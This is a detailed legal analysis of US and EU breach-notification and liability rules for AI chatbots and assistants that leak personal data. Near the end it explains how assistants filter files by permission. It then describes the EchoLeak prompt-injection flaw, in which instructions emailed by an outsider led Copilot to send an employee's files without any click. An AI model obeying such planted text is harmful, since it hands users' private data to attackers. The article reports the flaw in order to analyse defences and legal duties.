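Deadlines differ by state, and in Texas the deadline for telling the attorney general comes before the one for telling the people affected. Suppose a company discovers and confirms on 1 March that a fault has exposed the diagnoses of 600 Californians, 300 Texans and 100 New Yorkers. It must tell the Californians and New Yorkers by 31 March, and send California's attorney general a copy of the notice within 15 days of telling the Californians. It must also tell the Texas attorney general by 31 March, but has until 30 April to tell the Texans themselves. California and Texas allow extra time to work out the scope of the breach and secure the system,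 but New York allows it only for the needs of law enforcement.

The penalties for failing to notify people are modest for a large provider. Texas can fine a provider up to $100 per person for each day of delay. For those 300 Texans, the fine would be up to $30,000 a day and could reach the $250,000 cap on the ninth day. Texas can also seek between $2,000 and $50,000 for each violation. New York also caps its total per-notice penalties at $250,000.

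### When harm is unlikely

California and Texas require notice even if the company thinks nobody will suffer harm, according to two law firm summaries, DWT's *California* and DWT's *Texas*. New York makes an exception when someone with authorised access disclosed the information by mistake and the company reasonably concludes that misuse or financial harm is unlikely. The company must keep a written record of that conclusion for five years and, if the incident affects more than 500 New Yorkers, send it to the attorney general within ten days.

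Florida has a broader exception. Under section 501.171 of its statutes, unauthorised access is enough for a breach, but a company need not tell the people affected if it investigates, consults law enforcement and reasonably determines that identity theft or other financial harm is unlikely. This test leaves out most of the harm a chatbot could do to the people in the example leaks, because a former partner can learn a woman's new address, or a colleague can learn of a man's illness, without causing financial harm.

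### The recited address

The first example leak is not a reportable breach in California, New York or Texas. The chatbot gave out a woman's name, phone number and home address, and none of the three states' breach laws lists phone numbers or home addresses. The false-crime example is not reportable there either, because none of the laws lists accusations or criminal records.

The short lists make more sense given that legislators were concerned with identity theft. The Texas chapter is called the Identity Theft Enforcement and Protection Act. A criminal can use a social security number to open a credit account in someone else's name, but can do little with a home address alone. Texas also has a wider definition of "personal identifying information", which includes a name or date of birth on its own, but that definition applies to its ban on using another person's identity, while the notification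 duty depends on the narrower list.

The lists have since grown beyond financial fraud to include medical and genetic information. A state could also add home addresses, but companies would then have to send notices about details that phone books used to publish.

### A social security number from the training data

If the chatbot had instead recited the woman's name and Social Security number, the provider would need another reason not to notify her, because that combination is on all three lists.

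The provider could first argue that the user was authorised, because it had opened its chatbot to the public and the user asked an ordinary question without getting around any restriction. But permission to use a service doesn't cover everything the service might output. If a cash machine prints a stranger's statement, the customer was allowed to use the machine but has still acquired information that nobody meant him to have.

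The comparison works well for data the company intended to keep closed, such as another user's chats, but less well for text from an open web page. An acquisition must also compromise the data's security, confidentiality or integrity, and a number that anybody could already find online has little confidentiality left. The woman has a better case if the model learned the number from a stolen database that criminals had posted on an obscure forum, because the chatbot has made the number available to people who would never have visited the forum.

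The exception for public information covers only information lawfully made available to the general public from federal, state or local government records. The statute therefore doesn't cover a number in a court file that a clerk properly put online, but it does protect a number in a hacked customer list, however easy it is to find. Text scraped from the web contains both kinds, so a provider that wants to use the exception has to establish where the number came from. If the number appears in both a court file and a stolen database, the provider could argue that the lawful copy takes it outside the statute altogether.

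California requires a business that "owns or licenses" the data to tell the people affected. In a related section on reasonable security, those words include information kept in a customer account or for use in transactions with the person concerned, according to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023). Scraped data about a stranger fits neither description, but the word "include" means other cases could qualify.

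A business that maintains data it doesn't own must notify the owner immediately. The owner then has 30 days to tell the people affected, according to Data Protection Report's *California Tightens Data Breach Notification Timelines, Imposes 30-Day Notice Requirement* (2025). This works for a payroll contractor whose client is easy to identify. For a number scraped from a forum, the "owner" might be the forum's operator, the company that originally lost the data, or nobody the provider could find.

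The provider could also deny that its model's weights include personal information. California's AB 1008 counters that argument under the state's general privacy law, but the breach statute has no equivalent wording. An answer containing the number is certainly computerised data, but the provider may not have "maintained" the number if it deleted the training text and kept only the model.

A provider that did have to notify the woman might not know how to reach her. California then allows substitute notice, which means emailing people whose email addresses the company has, posting a prominent notice on its website for at least 30 days, and informing major statewide media. Announcing that a chatbot reveals Social Security numbers could prompt people to try to get them, so the provider would want to block the answer first. The statute allows some delay to restore the integrity of the system.

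### The payroll file

Every statute's list of protected data covers the payroll file because it contains names and social security numbers. The salaries alone would not qualify. The employer may still not have to report the leak, because of the good-faith exception. The employee asked the office assistant about staffing costs as part of his job and was not looking for his colleagues' numbers. If he closes the file and tells his manager, the employer has a strong argument in all three states that no breach occurred.

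Under the GDPR, by contrast, the same event is a breach and the employer must at least record it. The employee's reasons also matter. If he had asked the assistant for his manager's pay out of curiosity, he would not have been acting for the company's purposes. If he had forwarded the file to a friend, the exception would no longer apply, even though his original question was innocent.

The difference between access and acquisition matters once the good-faith exception fails. Suppose the curious employee reads the numbers on his screen and saves nothing. New York lists signs that someone "viewed" information as evidence of access, so the employer has a breach there. In California and Texas, the employer could argue that he viewed the numbers without acquiring them.

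That argument fits a folder left open on a server better than it fits a chatbot. An assistant sends its answer to the user's device and often keeps a copy in the chat history. New York treats signs that someone downloaded or copied information as evidence of acquisition. Courts in other states don't have to follow New York's wording, but they could reasonably find that a person who has received a written copy of the numbers has acquired them. In the original example, the employee almost certainly acquired the data, because the assistant handed over the file itself.

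### The stranger's diagnosis

All three states protect a name with a medical diagnosis. California requires a last name and at least a first initial, so its law would not apply if the conversation had given the patient's email address instead of his name. The laws of New York and Texas would still apply if the address identified him.

The user who found the conversation had no authority to read it, and the good-faith exception does not apply because she is not the company's employee. New York would treat her reading of the chat as access. California and Texas require acquisition, and the company has a stronger argument on that point than the employer did, because a web page can show a conversation without leaving her a lasting copy. But if she took a screenshot, as people who report such faults often do, she has acquired the data.

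The company's logs may show that her account loaded the chat, but not whether she photographed the screen. In both states, the company must also notify people if it reasonably believes an unauthorised person acquired their information. With hundreds of mixed-up accounts, it could not safely assume that nobody kept a copy.

In New York, the company might rely on the exception for inadvertent disclosures, since few strangers could make money from a diagnosis and the statute counts emotional harm only when the leak involves online login details. But the exception covers only disclosures by "persons authorized to access private information", which describes a clerk who emails the wrong attachment much better than software that confuses two accounts. The company could reply that it is the authorised person and its software acted for it. If that argument succeeded, New York would not require the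 company to notify a patient whose diagnosis a stranger had certainly read, while California might require notice because the stranger had probably copied it.

### The private claim in California

Notification does not compensate anyone. A separate provision, Civil Code section 1798.150, lets Californians sue over some failures to protect their data. It is part of the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). Under the text published by FindLaw, a plaintiff has to show:

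- that the leak involved unencrypted and unredacted personal information from a list similar to the one in the breach statute, or an email address with its password
- that the information was subject to "unauthorized access and exfiltration, theft, or disclosure"
- that this happened because the business failed in its duty to maintain reasonable security.

The chatbot's leak of the woman's address fails the first step. The payroll and diagnosis leaks pass it if the people affected live in California and the company is large enough for the Act to apply. One way to qualify is to have annual revenue above $26,625,000 (Cole and Ocampo, 2025, *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025*).

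The second requirement is ambiguous. It could mean that every plaintiff needs unauthorised access plus something else, or that a disclosure is enough by itself. In *Shah v. Capital One* (2025), a federal judge in California let a claim continue over website trackers that allegedly passed customers' data to other companies, although no hacker had broken in. Treating disclosure as enough helps people whose data leaks through a chatbot, because the company's own software discloses it. It also makes the dispute over acquisition less important, since the patient could sue over the company's disclosure of his diagnosis even if the person who saw it kept no copy.

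The provision has no exception for good-faith employees either, so colleagues in the payroll example might bring a claim over an event that their employer did not have to report, though they would first need to learn of it.

The last requirement will often be the hardest to meet. A Californian plaintiff has to show that the company's security was not appropriate, usually with little knowledge of how the company built its system, whereas the GDPR requires the controller to prove that its security was appropriate. If an office assistant can open folders that the employee using it cannot, that is fairly good evidence of poor access control, but an unusual fault that got past careful testing is weaker evidence of poor security.

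A successful plaintiff can recover actual losses or statutory damages, whichever is greater. The statute originally set statutory damages at $100 to $750 per consumer per incident. Cole and Ocampo report that the range has been $107 to $799 since January 2025. Under the provision reproduced by Counsel Stack, the California Privacy Protection Agency adjusts the amounts for inflation in odd-numbered years, so the next change is due on 1 January 2027.

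For a fault that exposes the diagnoses of 10,000 Californians, the range is:

10,000 × $107 = $1,070,000

10,000 × $799 = $7,990,000

The court chooses a figure based on factors such as the seriousness and duration of the misconduct, whether it was wilful, and the company's wealth. For a payroll file with 200 Californian employees, the same calculation gives $21,400 to $159,800. Lawyers' fees could easily exceed the lower amount, so suing over a small leak is unattractive.

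The calculation assumes one incident per person, but the provision does not define "incident". A model might give out the same memorised social security number to five users over a year. The woman could then argue that she had suffered five incidents, worth up to $3,995, while the provider could argue that one badly trained model is one incident.

A plaintiff must give the business 30 days' written notice before seeking statutory damages. If the business cures the violation in that time and promises in writing that there will be no more, the plaintiff can no longer seek those damages. Improving security after a breach does not cure that breach, so a provider that adds an output filter after receiving the notice would still face the claim. It is hard to see what else could cure a disclosure that a stranger has already read.

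### How far lawsuits have got

No court appears to have decided whether a model's answer can breach a state notification law or support damages under section 1798.150. The closest case is *Doe v. GitHub*, a class action that software developers brought in November 2022 against GitHub, its parent Microsoft, and OpenAI. It concerned Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and was trained on public code stored on GitHub.

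Most of the case concerned copyright and software licences, but it included a claim under section 1798.150. The complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *GitHub and OpenAI Accused of Violating the California Consumer Privacy Act* (2023), described Copilot's users as "unauthorized third parties" to whom the companies had exposed the developers' personal information. The developers also objected that the companies had offered no way to opt out or to delete the information from Copilot. OpenAI answered that only the state's privacy agency could enforce the rules on opt-outs, access and deletion, according to HackerNoon's *Details of the OpenAI Lawsuit*. OpenAI also called the allegations about its security vague.

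The court dismissed the privacy claims in May 2023 without deciding who was unauthorised. The developers had not identified any specific private information, as FindLaw's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* records, so they lacked standing, which in federal court requires a real injury that has happened or is about to happen. The judge allowed them to try again. McCarthy (2023), in *How Can AI Models Legally Obtain Training Data*, reports that their amended complaint used a definition in GitHub's privacy statement to argue that source code was itself "personal data". That may have helped their contract claim, but it moved the case further from leaks of people's private details.

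The judge's treatment of the code may be more useful to future privacy plaintiffs. The developers had examples of Copilot reproducing other people's licensed code, but not their own, so they couldn't seek damages. They could still ask for an injunction, because there was a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code later. The judge relied partly on their allegation that, in GitHub's own research, Copilot reproduced training code about 1% of the time. By the same reasoning, someone whose social security number was in a model's training text might get an injunction against its disclosure with good evidence that the model repeats such numbers, but she would get no damages until the model disclosed her own number.

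A plaintiff would first have to know that her personal details were in the training text. She may never find out that they came out in a stranger's chat, and a developer that keeps its training data secret makes the risk of a leak hard to prove. The federal standing requirement doesn't bind California's state courts, so a plaintiff might do better there.

A similar problem ended *Thele v. Google* in July 2026. The plaintiffs sued under wiretap and computer-access laws, complaining that Google had turned on its Gemini assistant by default in Gmail and other services, and that Gemini could have learned financial or medical details from their messages. According to Wen, writing on the blog Inside Class Actions, the court found no standing because the plaintiffs described what Gemini could do but didn't identify any data it had actually accessed or used. They also couldn't seek an injunction,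 since they could turn the feature off. The woman in the recited-address example has no setting to turn off, because she never used the chatbot.

Claims about the data an AI company collects have sometimes done better. In August 2025 a federal court refused to dismiss a wiretap claim against ConverseNow, whose AI assistant answers restaurants' phones, as WSGR Data Advisor's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) reports. The plaintiff could point to a particular call she had made to Domino's. In a proposed class action filed in September 2026, two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI let people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Neither suit is about a chatbot disclosing personal data in an answer.

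No court has yet ruled against OpenAI on these questions, even over an ordinary hack. In November 2025, attackers took data about OpenAI's users from Mixpanel, an analytics company it employed. Within weeks, a Californian sued both companies over the exposure of names, email addresses, locations and user IDs (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, 2025). The claims are negligence, breach of an implied contract and unjust enrichment (Top Class Actions, 2025). The list for section 1798.150 includes none of the exposed details, except an email address exposed with a password.

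According to the law firm blog Alston Privacy, OpenAI responded that its terms of use required users to take such disputes to individual arbitration, and Mixpanel argued that the plaintiffs had no standing. The plaintiffs withdrew before answering either argument. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI User Drops Privacy Class Action Over Mixpanel Data Breach* (2026) reports that the Californian's suit ended in May 2026 without prejudice, so he can sue again.

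An arbitration clause could block a class action over the leak of the stranger's diagnosis, because the stranger had an account and presumably accepted the terms. The clause is much harder to enforce against people who appear only in the training data, since they never agreed to it.

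## What do the rules for health, finance and other sectors add?

In the United States, whether federal law requires a leaked diagnosis to be reported can depend on whose chatbot disclosed it. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, protects information about an identifiable patient's health, care or payments when it is held by most healthcare providers, insurers, billing clearinghouses and their contractors ("business associates"). It does not cover the records these organisations keep as employers, so the payroll file in the second example would fall outside HIPAA even if the employer were a hospital.

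### A presumption of breach

eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, from the US government's online edition of its regulations, contains HIPAA's breach rule. It defines a breach as acquiring, accessing, using or disclosing protected health information in a way that HIPAA's privacy rules don't permit and that compromises its security or privacy. Unlike under the GDPR, no security measure has to fail. A receptionist who tells a neighbour about a patient's illness can cause a HIPAA breach. Much of the argument about whether a chatbot's answer is a security failure therefore falls away when the chatbot belongs to a hospital.

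If a disclosure violates the privacy rules, the breach rule presumes a breach. The hospital can rebut this by showing a low probability that anyone has compromised the information. Its risk assessment must consider at least four factors:

1. what the information was, including how easily it identifies the patient
2. who used or received it
3. whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
4. how far the hospital has reduced the risk since.

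The rule also has three exclusions. Two cover honest mistakes within an organisation. For example, if a nurse's office assistant fetches the wrong patient's chart, there would normally be no breach if she does not use or share the chart further. The third applies when the hospital believes in good faith that the recipient could not have retained the information.

A hospital must notify patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering a breach. A breach counts as discovered on the day the hospital knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence, so ignoring complaints does not postpone the deadline. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must tell the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) at the same time as the patients. It can report smaller breaches to HHS once a year. If a breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the hospital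 must also inform the news media there.

Before a chatbot provider handles patient data for a hospital, the two must sign a business associate agreement. The agreement limits what the provider may do with the data and requires it to protect the data, report improper disclosures and hold its subcontractors to the same terms. When the agreement ends, the provider must return or destroy the data if feasible. A provider that has fine-tuned a model on patient notes can hardly return what the model memorised, and destroying it might mean deleting the model. Pasting patient notes into a chatbot whose provider has not signed an agreement is normally an improper disclosure by the doctor, even if the chatbot never reproduces the notes in its output.

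### The stranger's diagnosis, twice

Suppose the third example leak happens in a hospital's patient chatbot, which a provider runs under a business associate agreement. A fault puts one patient's conversation, with his name and diagnosis, into another patient's chat history. None of the exclusions applies, because the other patient doesn't work for the hospital and had time to read and copy the text. The four factors don't help the hospital much either, because the conversation names him and the other patient has viewed it and has no professional duty to keep it secret. Her written promise to delete the chat would reduce the risk, but the hospital would be relying on the word of someone it barely knows, so it should still notify him.

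The notice may still take months to reach the patient. If the provider discovers the fault on 1 March, it must tell the hospital by 30 April at the latest. If the hospital first learns of the fault that day, it then has up to 60 days, until 29 June, to tell the patient. But if the provider counts as the hospital's agent, its knowledge counts as the hospital's, and the hospital must tell the patient by 30 April. Whether the provider is an agent depends largely on how much the hospital controls its work. State breach laws may set an earlier deadline.

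If the patient had typed the same diagnosis into a general-purpose chatbot, HIPAA would not apply, because the company running it isn't treating him or working for anyone who is. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not describe ChatGPT Health, a version for medical questions, as HIPAA compliant. A lawyer quoted in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) warns that records lose their HIPAA protection when people share them with the service, though the hospital's own copy stays protected. State laws still apply to the service, and a federal breach rule for companies outside HIPAA may too, so the lawyer goes too far when she argues that OpenAI is bound only by its own promises.

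### When the company itself is the leak

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces the *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024), which applies to vendors of "personal health records" that HIPAA does not cover. A breach occurs when someone acquires unsecured health information from such a record without the individual's authorisation. Amendments in force since July 2024 make explicit that a breach includes an unauthorised disclosure by the company itself.

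The FTC had already read the rule this way in two cases from 2023. It alleged that GoodRx, which offers prescription discounts and online doctor's appointments, had broken its privacy promises by telling advertising platforms such as Facebook and Google about users' medicines and health conditions. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million and, as the FTC announced, to stop sharing health data for advertising. The developer of Premom, an ovulation-tracking app, agreed to pay a $100,000 federal penalty to settle similar allegations. Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces Second Enforcement Action Under Health Breach Notification Rule* reports that the developer paid another $100,000 to Connecticut, Oregon and the District of Columbia.

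Both companies shared the data deliberately, but the rule also covers accidental disclosures, as when a chatbot shows a user someone else's diagnosis. One of the model notices the FTC drafted for companies is about an employee who mistakenly posted a customer database online.

The FTC's rule also undercuts two arguments that a chatbot company could make under state breach laws. The company could not rely on having authorised the user to use the chatbot, because only the patient's authorisation counts. It would also struggle to argue that the user saw the diagnosis without acquiring it. The FTC treats reading information as acquiring it, and presumes acquisition after unauthorised access unless the company has reliable evidence to the contrary. The FTC also declined to copy HIPAA's exclusions for honest mistakes.

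The deadlines are close to HIPAA's. A company has 60 days to tell the people affected, and must tell the FTC at the same time if there are at least 500 of them. It can report smaller breaches to the FTC annually. It must also notify the media if a breach affects 500 or more residents of a state.

### Is a health chatbot a personal health record?

Between January and March 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity launched health products, according to IAPP's *The health AI agent rush*. HIPAA may well apply to Amazon's product, which serves members of its clinic chain, One Medical. The consumer products outside HIPAA may count as personal health records under the FTC's rule. The rule defines these as electronic records of a person's identifiable health information that are technically able to draw information from multiple sources and are managed, shared and controlled by or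 mainly for that person.

The FTC illustrates the definition with hypothetical health advice websites. A site that only provides information about illnesses is not a personal health record, because it keeps nothing about the visitor. Adding a login and a symptom tracker creates a health record, but the record's only source is the user. If the site also collects the user's location, it meets the definition. The second source does not have to supply health information, and the feature counts even if a user never turns it on.

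OpenAI's current product easily meets this test. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how US users can connect hospital records and data from Apple Health, which collects readings from phones and wearable devices. If a fault showed a stranger a conversation based on this data, OpenAI would probably have to notify the user under the FTC's rule.

It is less clear whether the FTC's rule covers a diagnosis that someone types into an ordinary chat. A chatbot that keeps its users' conversations and can read their calendars arguably draws on multiple sources. But the FTC also requires an offering to relate "more than tangentially to health", and gives the example of a general retailer whose app does not qualify just because it records the purchase of a pregnancy test. A general-purpose chatbot resembles that retailer's app until its company promotes it for health. OpenAI now promotes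 ChatGPT for health, and reports that more than 300 million people ask it health questions every week.

Health chats are also becoming less separate from other chats. OpenAI found that over 70% of health conversations among early users took place outside the dedicated health area, so it now lets ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. A chat about restaurants could therefore contain details from a hospital file. Even if the user disconnects the hospital, these details stay in the chat history until the user deletes the conversation.

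The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* suggests that the FTC's rule may protect users of such products, while Hooper Lundy's *OpenAI and Anthropic Launch Health-Focused Version of Consumer LLMs* calls the regulatory position unclear. Both published cases ended in settlements, so neither tested the FTC's reading in court.

The 2024 amendments may not survive such a test. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024), a dissent, argues that they exceed what Congress allowed. The statute protects information created or received by a healthcare provider or a similar body. The FTC counts app developers as healthcare providers because they offer health apps, which Holyoak considers circular. She also objects that requiring an app to be able to draw some information from a second source excludes very little, because almost any app can do so.

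Even on Holyoak's narrower reading, a chatbot connected to hospital records may be covered. She accepted that the original 2009 rule applied to GoodRx because it received prescription data from pharmacies and other sources for consumers to manage. ChatGPT likewise receives hospital records for its users to manage. Her objections are much stronger against a claim about a diagnosis that a user typed in, because no doctor or hospital supplied it to the chatbot.

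Andrew Ferguson, who joined Holyoak's dissent, now chairs the FTC. In September 2026 the agency withdrew a 2021 policy statement that had applied the rule to health apps, and called the statement "obsolete," according to MLex's *US FTC withdraws Health Breach Notification Rule policy statement* (2026). The withdrawal did not repeal the rule, and an FTC spokesperson told CyberScoop that the 2024 amendments still include health apps (*FTC rescinds policy statement requiring health apps to notify customers*). A company that relied on the withdrawal to avoid reporting a breach would be taking a considerable risk, but the current leadership may be reluctant to bring a borderline case.

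### Broken promises and deleted models

The FTC can also act without the breach rule. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices, such as misleading privacy promises. It also bans unfair practices, which cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. In July 2026 the FTC, California and Utah sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers. Physicians Practice's *An odor of mendacity* (2026) describes allegations about health data shared with advertisers and about unwanted subscriptions. The FTC relied on Section 5 and a law on online shopping, not the breach rule. The columnist's explanation, which is not the FTC's, is that Hims provides actual medical care and so falls under HIPAA.

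Section 5 does not require companies to notify anyone, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation, but it can obtain orders that change how a company operates, including orders to delete models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about its face recognition technology, to delete the models it had developed with their photos. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built on data that its children's app had collected without parental consent. A 2023 settlement required Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, to delete face recognition data and the models based on it. The GoodRx order was milder and made the company tell advertisers to delete the data it had sent them, as Axios' *GoodRx fined $1.5M for sharing health data with Facebook and Google* (2023) reports.

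None of these orders concerned a large language model, which would cost far more to replace, but the same reasoning could still apply. OpenAI promises not to train its main models on connected medical records or the conversations that use them. If it broke that promise and a model then output a patient's records, the FTC could argue that the company should not keep a model it had built by deceiving people. The argument would be much weaker if a fault had mixed up two accounts, because deleting the model would not fix the fault.

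### Banks, brokers and listed companies

US finance has several reporting rules that protect different things. The Safeguards Rule, which the FTC issued under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, covers many financial firms that are not banks, including mortgage brokers and tax preparers. Federal banking regulators enforce a separate rule with a 36-hour reporting deadline. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates brokers and investment advisers through Regulation S-P and also requires listed companies to disclose serious incidents to investors.

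| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Rule | Someone acquires unencrypted information on at least 500 customers without their authorisation | 30 days after discovery | FTC |
| 36-hour rule | An incident materially disrupts a bank's services or operations, or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours after the bank determines this | The bank's federal regulator |
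| Regulation S-P | Someone has probably accessed or used sensitive customer information without authorisation, unless substantial harm or inconvenience is unlikely | 30 days after the firm becomes aware | The customers affected |
| SEC disclosure rule | A cybersecurity incident is material to investors | Four business days after the company determines this | The public |

Suppose a bank's chatbot shows one customer another's account statement. Under older guidance from the banking regulators, a bank should inform its regulator as soon as possible about unauthorised access to sensitive customer information, and tell the affected customer if misuse has occurred or is reasonably possible. The 36-hour rule does not apply, because the bank's services keep running.

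If the chatbot belonged to a stockbroker, Regulation S-P would apply. The 2024 amendments that introduced customer notices gave larger firms until December 2025 to comply and smaller ones until June 2026. They also require a broker to ensure that its service providers, which would include a chatbot provider with access to customer information, report a breach to it within 72 hours.

Investors in a large bank would hardly care about one misdirected statement, but they might care about a flaw that exposed a million customers' data. The SEC's rule covers accidental exposures as well as attacks. The company must decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay, so it can't put off that decision to avoid the four-day deadline.

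### Several reports for one leak in Europe

The EU's sector rules mostly protect services and systems, while the GDPR protects the people whom the data is about. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors such as healthcare, energy and cloud computing. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. The AI Act regulates AI systems and models, and sets separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models.

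| Law | Trigger | First deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after awareness | Data protection authority |
| NIS2 | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss, or considerable damage to others | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | National cybersecurity authority or response team |
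| DORA | A major incident involving information technology | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of awareness | Financial regulator |
| AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay | The Commission's AI Office |

Ransomware that shuts down a power station's control system may need an NIS2 report, but it needs no GDPR notice if it affects no personal data. Disclosing the stranger's diagnosis does require a GDPR notice, though a single misdirected conversation probably causes too little damage to require an NIS2 report.

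If a European hospital's chatbot mixed up thousands of patients' conversations and the hospital had to shut it down, the hospital would have to notify its data protection authority. It might also have to send an early warning to the cybersecurity authority under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. A chatbot provider that counts as a cloud service under NIS2 might have to file its own report. NIS2 authorities may not fine an organisation for conduct that a data protection authority has already fined it for.

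For a bank, DORA's reporting duties replace those of NIS2 but not those of the GDPR. An accidental leak normally counts as major, and so reportable under DORA, only if it affects critical services and passes at least two thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients. A bank might therefore have to report a chatbot leak involving 50 customers only to the data protection authority. The single reporting point proposed in the Digital Omnibus would change where companies file these reports, but each law would keep its own conditions for when a report is required.

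As of December 2026, the AI Act requires only providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health and violations of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine the providers of those models since August 2026.

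Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so on a literal reading, a model reciting one person's address could count as a serious incident. Regulators are more likely to want reports of flaws that affect many people. A code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed gives providers 15 days to make an initial report of a fundamental-rights violation and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights.

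Article 73 of the Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days. But in May 2026, EU legislators agreed, in a separate AI bill from the Digital Omnibus package, to postpone the rules that define and govern most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, Article 73 applies to few systems. It will eventually cover a system that decides which emergency patients a hospital treats first, but not a general-purpose chatbot that recites a woman's address, because answering questions is not one of the Act's high-risk uses.

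## Who must report when an assistant or agent leaks an organisation's files?

An organisation that connects an AI assistant to its files usually has to report any leak itself, even when another company built the assistant and caused the fault. The payroll leak in the second example involves three organisations: the employer, the assistant's supplier and the firm whose model the assistant runs on. Their duties depend partly on where the failure happened.

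### How an assistant finds a file

Before anyone asks a question, the assistant's software builds an index by splitting each document into passages and converting each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages with the closest embeddings and copies them into the model's input.

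Matching files to a question by meaning does not take confidentiality into account. The payroll spreadsheet may be the best match in the whole company for a question about staffing costs, so a separate permission check has to keep it out. Typically the software stores each file's access list with the index and drops any passage that the person asking could not open. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, works roughly like this. Employers can add further rules, such as a policy that makes Copilot skip emails labelled confidential.

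The system has to check a user's access before the text reaches the model, because an instruction to keep salaries secret is only more text in the input, and the model may not follow it. Some assistants read everything through one powerful account and rely on a later step to apply each user's limits. If that step fails, every employee can in effect read whatever that account can. The index's copy of the access list can also be out of date. If personnel locks a folder on Monday and the index copies the new list on Wednesday, the assistant uses the old one for two days.

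### Three ways the files get out

In the simplest failure, the assistant is not at fault. If someone left the payroll folder open to all staff years ago, the permission check works correctly and lets the file through. The failure is the employer's, because it controls the permissions. In its January report on breach notifications, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD (2026), links central management and auditing of permissions to the GDPR's requirements on data protection by design.

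A product fault can also override permissions or rules that the employer set correctly. In early 2026, Copilot's chat summarised emails labelled confidential, although employers had set up policies to prevent this. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, reports that Microsoft first identified the bug on 21 January. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the bug affected the Sent and Draft folders but not inboxes, and notes that a sent message often includes the incoming emails it replies to.

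Microsoft confirmed the bug on 18 February and said that nobody had seen data they weren't already authorised to see. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) objects that this misses the point, because employers had configured the software to exclude those emails. Both may be right. A user who gets a summary of an email he wrote himself has learned nothing new, so it is hard to identify an unauthorised disclosure. But a company that handles data for an employer must follow the employer's instructions, and Copilot processed emails that the instructions excluded. That could violate the GDPR without being a breach that anyone must report. The OECD's entry *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) says that the bug led to "privacy breaches", but its summary was written by software and doesn't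 identify anyone who saw someone else's email.

The third failure comes from text planted by an outsider. A model can process a sentence in a document as a command, because both reach it in the same input. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security described such a flaw in Copilot and named it EchoLeak. An outsider could email an employee instructions meant for the assistant. If Copilot later fetched that email while answering an unrelated question, it could send the outsider material from the employee's files without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

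Permission checks do little against an attack like EchoLeak, because Copilot was reading only what the employee was allowed to read. Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI* explains that the "rule of 2" in the AEPD's guidance on AI agents warns against combining uncontrolled input, sensitive data and automatic action. The rule fits this case well because EchoLeak needed all three.

A flaw that nobody has exploited is not a personal data breach, because no data has leaked. If someone had exploited EchoLeak, each affected employer would have had a breach in which an unknown attacker received the data. Many employers would have learned of it only if Microsoft told them.

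### What the supplier owes the employer

For an office assistant, the employer is normally the controller because it decides that staff should be able to search the company's documents and which folders to include. The supplier that runs the assistant is the processor, and the firm that provides the model is often a further processor working for the supplier. The employer remains the controller even though it can't inspect the model or the search software.

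Article 33(2) of the GDPR requires a processor (here, the supplier) to notify the controller (the employer) "without undue delay" after becoming aware of a breach, but sets no limit in hours. Under the EDPB's guidelines, the supplier needs only to establish that a breach has happened before telling the employer, which then assesses the risk and decides whether to notify the authority. The EDPB considers the employer aware of the breach once the supplier has told it, so a slow supplier delays the report to the authority but doesn't shorten the employer's 72 hours to make it.

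The contract between customer and supplier has to require the supplier to help with breach notification. Many customers negotiate a fixed deadline for the supplier to notify them, such as 24 or 48 hours. In its standard data protection terms for business customers, Microsoft promises notice "promptly and without undue delay" and says that giving notice is not an admission of fault. It sends the notice to the customer's administrators by whatever means it chooses. The customer has to keep their contact details current and could miss the notice if the listed administrator has left.

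A contract can allow the supplier to notify the authority on the employer's behalf, but the employer remains legally responsible for the notification.

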